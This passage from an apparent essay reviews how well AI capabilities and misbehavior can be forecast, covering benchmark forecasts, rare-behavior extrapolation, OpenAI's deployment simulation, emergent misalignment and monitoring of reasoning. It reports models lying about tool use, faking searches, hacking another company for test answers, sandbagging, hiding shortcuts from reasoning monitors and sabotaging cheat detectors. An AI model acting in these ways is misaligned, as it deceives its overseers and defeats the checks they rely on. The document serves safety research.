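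Progress on these tasks may also reveal little about performance on ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be graded by a program. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from such tests with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. For the same models, at 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Critics have suggested that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, Hong (2026) provides similar evidence in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard the organization expects of employees.

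### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

People can also use judgment instead of a fitted curve, and several have made forecasts that we can check. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict test scores, including scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six statistical methods on past data and used the best to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming repairs. A group of forecasters published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It included a forecast for SWE-bench, which a reader checked in August in the comments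 on *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The last forecast in the table comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 50% |
| 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025: 9% chance (experts), 2% (superforecasters) | Happened in July 2025 |
| February 2025 | 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 | About 81% |
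| April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | 75% |
| January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 (likely range 15 to 40) | About 40 hours by November |

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so they can't correct their errors just by raising their forecasts. The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were far too low, and those from early 2025 were somewhat high. Pimpale and colleagues had even warned that theirs might be too conservative. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having thought there were good arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but the best model then had a horizon of little more than 2 hours.

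Cotra's case shows how hard it is to revise a forecast in the middle of a trend. Within weeks of Cotra's January forecast, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure is at the top of Cotra's original range and well below the revised guess. Neither forecast is clearly wrong, because other models may do better than GPT-6 Astra and METR's new tasks are not the ones Cotra was forecasting.

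Forecasters have even less evidence when a test is new. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle environments and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize. Forecasters can't extrapolate from a score near zero because, as Schaeffer and colleagues explained, it doesn't show whether models are close to succeeding or far from it. They could have looked at the previous version of the test instead, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent eighteen months later. That record would have suggested that models would do well on the new test fairly soon, though perhaps not within eight months.

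GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that ARC Prize had verified but that was adapted to OpenAI's models. That was nearly 30 points higher than the model's other result that month. A forecast of a score therefore has to specify the software around the model as well as the date, and few published forecasts do.

### Whether perplexity measures capability

What loss can predict became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss on text the model has not seen. Its logarithm is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

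Pachocki also published log-perplexities for OpenAI's own models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the mathematics model. OpenAI measured the log-perplexities on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

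That is a forecast, but it doesn't name a capability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the scale. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after the models existed, and anyone using Du's thresholds would have to do the same. Mowshowitz also noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Models improved a lot in those years, so most of OpenAI's progress must have come from later stages of training.

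Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them in detail.

First, loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a company could raise its model's loss without making the model weaker. In an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any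 text containing a Z. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much the first drawback matters. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters and predicted their scores on Epoch AI's index from their release dates and their perplexity before reinforcement learning. The fit was close (R² = 0.90). At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. So a cap on perplexity might at most halve the pace of progress, though the confidence interval for the share of progress that would continue runs from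 35 to 75 percent.

This supports part of each side's case. Perplexity is highly informative about capability, and measuring it on prose instead of code made little difference, which addresses one complaint about OpenAI's figures. But about half of the progress came from sources other than lower perplexity. That share may be higher under a cap, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Loss looks useful for forecasting capability when one also knows the date and the training methods, but rather poor alone.

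### Foreseeable scores and foreseeable dangers

Even if forecasters could predict every test score a year ahead, they would still have to work out what a model with those scores could do to people. The scoring debate bears on this because a single mistake can ruin a real task, just as it fails an exact-match test. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and one mistake sets off an alarm. An agent whose success rate per step improves from 0.8 to 0.99 goes from failing nearly nine times in ten to succeeding nine times in ten. The danger jumps even though the underlying skill grew smoothly. Schaeffer's argument helps forecasters here, because they can predict the jump by measuring the single steps.

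If attackers can try repeatedly, a model becomes dangerous earlier than the test suggests. When the chance of success at each step is 0.8, a single attempt has an 11 percent chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 90 percent. At 0.5 per step, a test of 100 questions would probably show no successes, yet 1,000 attempts have a 62 percent chance of producing at least one. A developer who reports that a model lacks an ability should therefore say how many attempts the claim covers.

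Performance curves can't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any subject. The game's makers had released every capability of GPT-3 along with the one they wanted. To show how a harmful use can go unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues also asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would offend again. Nobody had designed the models for this task, and the researchers think no machine should do it.

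Extrapolating only from scores on tasks that a program can check can also make a danger seem closer than it is. In March 2026 Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, which many people regard as one of the most dangerous thresholds. Progress on checkable tasks has been rapid since then. But for its November update METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

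For many purposes, though, a rough forecast is enough. As in the Edinburgh manhole case, it is possible to foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing its exact course. Even without a scaling law, developers can expect a model with better programming skills to be better at breaking into computers. OpenAI expected this in July 2026, which is why it was testing its models' hacking ability, but it did not foresee that the models would hack another company to get the test's answers.

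## Whether misbehavior can be forecast before release

Developers can forecast how often a model will misbehave once it is finished. The main difficulty is scale, because a safety test may contain a thousand requests while a popular assistant handles billions. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below about three in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so there could still be as many as three million failures in a billion requests.

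Researchers at Anthropic have tried to forecast misbehavior before release by extrapolating from the worst results of a small test, while researchers at OpenAI have replayed old conversations with a new model. Both groups checked their forecasts against outcomes.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Sending a query once shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a finer measure, the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a given query produces a given behavior. For example, a model might explain how to make chlorine gas only once in 10,000 attempts at the same query. A single attempt would almost certainly miss this, but the elicitation probability shows how close the model is to failing.

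Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

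The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, whose tail is straight on this scale.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst query has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in rarity shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value.

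| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, which they call the worst-query risk. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give developers false confidence. This happened 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

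The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts outside the 72 percent must have missed by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, which makes these errors less serious than they seem. In most experiments, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of answers.

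Misbehavior that is rare on any single query can become likely over many queries. If each query has a 1 in 50,000 chance of eliciting it, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 queries is 86 percent.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test set has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On those questions, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also reveal little about what a model does when it is free to act.

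### When the test lacks the worst kind of query

All these forecasts assume that test queries and real-world queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. That was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it.

The forecast can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works far better than the rest. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing no such query, and fitting a line to the others would not detect it. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten such queries.

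Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found errors of this sort with real prompts. They applied the same method to messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. By contrast, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for 7,725 harmful queries, with 30 percent in the test set and 70 percent standing in for real use. But these were 25 paraphrases each of 309 queries, split at random, so almost every query standing in for real use had another version of itself in the test set.

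Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the forecast works. In their main language experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. When they trained only for an accurate forecast, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* had warned that a system could become easier to predict by getting worse. When they allowed only adjustments that would lower a risk score, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the model became much less likely to leak the password. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model has, but the result suggests that the foreseeability of a model's failures depends partly on how its developers train it.

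### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, uses real queries, so researchers don't have to invent realistic ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and another language model, the grader, checks each response for kinds already on a list. The share of responses the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

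The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its list of 20 behaviors included harassment, sexual content, lying about tool results, and falsely claiming to have finished work. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but finalized those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The outcomes could not have influenced the second set, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model. The researchers later found two mistakes in the figures they compared the forecasts with, and correcting each one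 made their method look worse.

### How the forecasts compared with the outcomes

One comparison tested the simulation against OpenAI's existing tests, which use conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. It covered nine kinds of disallowed content in each of three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 (92 percent), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54 percent). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

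OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports that the forecast rates were close to the real ones, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, though, because some behaviors are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

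Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast for GPT-5.4, and it did not. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average penalty was slightly higher. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
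| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive because the rate had more than tripled. The least accurate forecast was for *calculator hacking*, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

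Among behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat the "no change" forecast in 8 of 11 cases. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about these behaviors, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be. A forecast of no change is also bound to do badly on behaviors selected because they changed. Among the nine behaviors that changed less, the simulation beat that forecast in only three cases. A developer who acted on every change in the simulation would have caught the rise in lying about tools, but would also have expected fabricated facts to fall by half when they increased.

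### Where the errors came from

Such a forecast can go wrong if users talk to the new model differently or if the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, collected after release. Any remaining difference between the simulated and real rates of misbehavior had to come from the simulation.

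Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, were of this kind. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a problem they say they have since fixed. If they are right, much of the unpredictability came from the test setup rather than the model.

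The real rates also change over time. A typical behavior's rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks. Forecasts based on the most recent conversations may therefore be more accurate.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. To check how realistic the results were, another model compared a real record with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrong only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original record, the code as it stood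 at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

OpenAI has used the method in its releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, called it "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison is more reliable than a forecast of the actual rate, because a flaw in the simulation may affect both models similarly.

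OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behavior just below that limit would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. Jones and colleagues' method can extrapolate to rarer behaviors, but only if the test set contains the right kinds of queries.

Another approach is to search for rare failures and estimate how rare they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, try variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts count as failures after two rounds, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 500. They used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output, sometimes with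 only 200 runs. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, so the estimates don't measure how often real users would see these failures.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64 percent of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, which is only a little better than chance.

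*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) analyzed forecasts made from public chat data in more detail and with more models than earlier work. It found that 95 percent of these forecasts came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The method also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to the real one, although the public conversations were with much older models that did not do this. So forecasters can use conversations in which the failure never happened, as long as those conversations give the new model an opportunity to fail in that way.

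The public forecasts were worst for the six behaviors most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and 3 percent of the sample was a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

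### What evaluation awareness does to a forecast

A test can give the wrong rate of misbehavior if the model recognizes it as a test, so Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave a separate copy of the model records of GPT-5.2's behavior and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for *metagaming*, reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

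| Setting | Judged to be a test | Metagaming in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

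Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 conversations that it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it is suspicious as often as the copy was, it will misbehave about 94.6 times per 100,000 in real use and 94.9 times in the simulation, so the forecast will be almost exactly right. A traditional test that the model recognizes 99 percent of the time would make the forecast too low by a factor of nearly 100. A forecast can therefore be accurate even if the model is sometimes suspicious, as long as it is about equally suspicious in the test and in real use. The forecast can also be too high, if a model expects a particular test to reward misbehavior.

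This is an extreme example. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in only 27 percent of the scheming tests. But the results still support using real conversations as test material, at least for chatbots.

Other evidence suggests that these measurements will become harder to trust. Both the measurements and the graders for misaligned behavior rely partly on models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It could also underperform on tests without being caught when told to do so. The AI news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, the Deployment Simulation paper's first author, as "very worried" that the model was already doing this on safety tasks it dislikes.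 This is a suspicion, not a finding, but Williams works on monitoring these models.

### Failures that nobody had listed

Developers can partly predict how often a known behavior will occur, but they can seldom predict which responses will contain it. They also can't rely on a grader to count behaviors that nobody has named, because it counts only what it is set up to detect.

Calculator hacking was a new kind of misbehavior that appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found it when they ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release, so the audit would have revealed the problem in advance if OpenAI had used it. This is encouraging, but it is one case, the behavior was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it. After the release of GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no other new kind of misbehavior. They assumed that the audit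 would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, which would rule out new behaviors more common than about one in 35,000 conversations.

In January, OpenAI described another way to find unlisted failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used language models to look for conversations in which the user became more upset or frustrated, assess whether the assistant had caused this, and group similar cases. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The problem became apparent only when the user ran the macro and complained.

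This method needs users' reactions, so it finds failures only after release, but developers can then add those failures to the list for the next model. It is probably also weak at finding failures that users enjoy, such as flattery. More capable judges did better in Sheahan's tests, where GPT-5 beat o3 and o3 beat o1, so the method may improve along with the models it checks.

To test how well its monitoring of coding agents handles unexpected misbehavior, OpenAI removed one category of misbehavior at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor is a model that rates each case from 0 to 4 for severity. Of the cases it had rated 3 with full instructions, it still rated 95 percent at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. The monitor would therefore have detected most of this behavior even if nobody had listed it, but staff, who mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, would probably have left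 more than half of it unreviewed.

Even a perfect audit finds only misbehavior that can occur in the replayed conversations. Replaying ordinary chats would probably not have revealed the break-in of July 2026, which happened during a hacking test. Williams and colleagues warn that a new model's tools and abilities may create dangers that old conversations do not reveal.

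## Whether the side effects of training can be foreseen

Developers can replay old conversations only after they have trained the new model. Predicting side effects from the training examples beforehand would be cheaper and sometimes safer. Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a purpose such as writing code or answering customers. In several experiments since 2025, fine-tuning also changed behavior that had no obvious connection with its purpose.

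### Insecure code

The best-known case comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* the following January. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. The code in one reply copied a file, as the user had asked, then gave everyone on the computer permission to change it.

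After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80 percent of new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to grade the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and advised someone tired of a husband to consider a hitman. The researchers had selected these eight questions. On a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance, the preprint reported a rate of about 6 percent.

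To find the cause of the broad misalignment, Betley and colleagues changed one thing at a time. A model trained on secure code for similar tasks did not become misaligned, so training on code alone does not explain the misalignment. Another model, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests. The most informative control used equally insecure code, but the user had asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. They infer that the model responds to the intent that the answers it is trained on seem to express, not only to their content.

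The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50 percent in GPT-4.1. Stopping training early did not seem to be a remedy, because the model's skill at the task and its misalignment did not develop in separate stages.

Researchers had reported since 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even if nobody intended it, but hostility toward people in answers to ordinary questions was new. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts failed to predict it in a pre-registered survey. The respondents rated how surprising they would find each result on a long list that included the real ones. Their surprise is stronger evidence that broad misalignment was hard to foresee because they did not have to think of it themselves. But they rated surprise rather than probability, so we don't know what odds they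 would have given.

The result was unforeseen, but foreseeable in the sense that anyone who fine-tuned a model on insecure code and asked it a few unrelated questions would have found it. Before 2025, though, hardly anyone had a reason to ask those questions.

### What counts as emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*. They use "emergent" much as writers on emergent abilities do. However, they also cite later work that found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so small models show it too, though usually more weakly. "Misalignment" is also slightly awkward if it means harm that comes from what a system pursues, because Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as diffuse and not directed at a goal. That description resembles the jumble of habits that Greenblatt suspected in Claude.

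A forum post about a student project at Georgia Tech, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, objects that researchers apply the name too freely. It distinguishes three levels of generalization, using a model trained to give risky financial advice:

1. The model gives risky financial advice to people who ask for financial advice.
2. It gives the same advice in reply to an open question, such as "What is your wish?"
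3. It expresses hostility to humans on all sorts of subjects.

The post would reserve "emergent" for the third level. The first level is what the training was meant to produce, and the second is a kind of overfitting, in which the model applies what it learned in situations where it shouldn't.

The students fine-tuned a small model on ordinary datasets, including medical questions, customer support and fiction. Under the usual grading, several of the models looked misaligned. But the model trained on fiction had answered a question about scuba diving with a rambling story, which the grader counted as harmful. When the students told the grader what the training data contained and asked it to look only for the third level, the measured rates of misalignment fell sharply, with only traces left in the models trained on finance and fiction.

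A co-author of the original study replied that loose grading matters less when the question is whether the effect exists at all, since reporting 15 percent when the true figure is 5 percent would not change the answer. Loose grading matters a great deal when researchers compare models, because one model may produce more answers of the second level. This seems right, and it weakens some of the *Nature* results more than others. Praise for enslaving humans, after training on code, clearly belongs to the third level. The comparisons of rates are less certain, since Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers became more common when the questions resembled the training data in format.

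### Traits that pass through numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on about 10,000 of the sequences. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

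Engineers had long trained models to imitate other models, and they expected the student model to learn what was in the teacher's answers. They later found that a trait could also pass through data that had no visible connection with it, so nobody could find the trait by reading the data. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A developer can therefore treat that shared origin as a warning sign, even when the data looks harmless.

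The traits can be more complex than a favorite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model partly learned a hidden rule to answer in French after a female name, from number sequences that contained neither names nor French. Another student picked up a tendency to cheat at chess. It is less clear how far this applies to the full training of a large model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

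### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

In the insecure-code study, people deliberately put the bad examples in the data. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began doing things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating.

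By then, this kind of result was fairly predictable. Taylor and colleagues had shown in August 2025 that fine-tuning a model on examples of harmless cheating could make it misaligned more broadly. The new finding was that the model could become misaligned through its own trial and error, on tasks that a company actually used.

Two later projects tested whether the result holds elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) replicated it with a simple open-source task, averaging four or five training runs for each condition. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tested several open models and found that they cheated consistently but showed the severe misalignment on only some tests. So a developer who sees a model learning to cheat should look for wider effects, but can't yet predict which ones will appear.

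### Warmth and accuracy

Training can have harmful side effects even when the data contains nothing bad. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, making the style warmer but keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs and tested them on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

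The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.43-point average.) To check whether fine-tuning in general caused the increase, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better.

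There was reason to expect this because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people often soften the truth to preserve a relationship, and earlier work had found that training models to please people can make them less truthful. Their study showed that changing style alone can have this effect, and that common tests may miss it. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on MMLU, and all five did on school mathematics. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the training had changed only the tone.

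### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to that model's safety. The figures come from the accompanying safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

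Over the training run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of cheating, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have shown an improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the frequency of mentions of cheating stayed about the same throughout.

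OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, had predicted this kind of failure. It found that a second model could catch cheating much better if it read the reasoning as well as the actions, and warned that penalizing incriminating thoughts would teach a model to cheat without writing them down. Google's account adds a measurement, and evidence that a developer can penalize these thoughts by mistake. Knowing about the danger did not prevent the error, because the staff did not realize that the penalty was reaching the reasoning.

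### Screening the data before training

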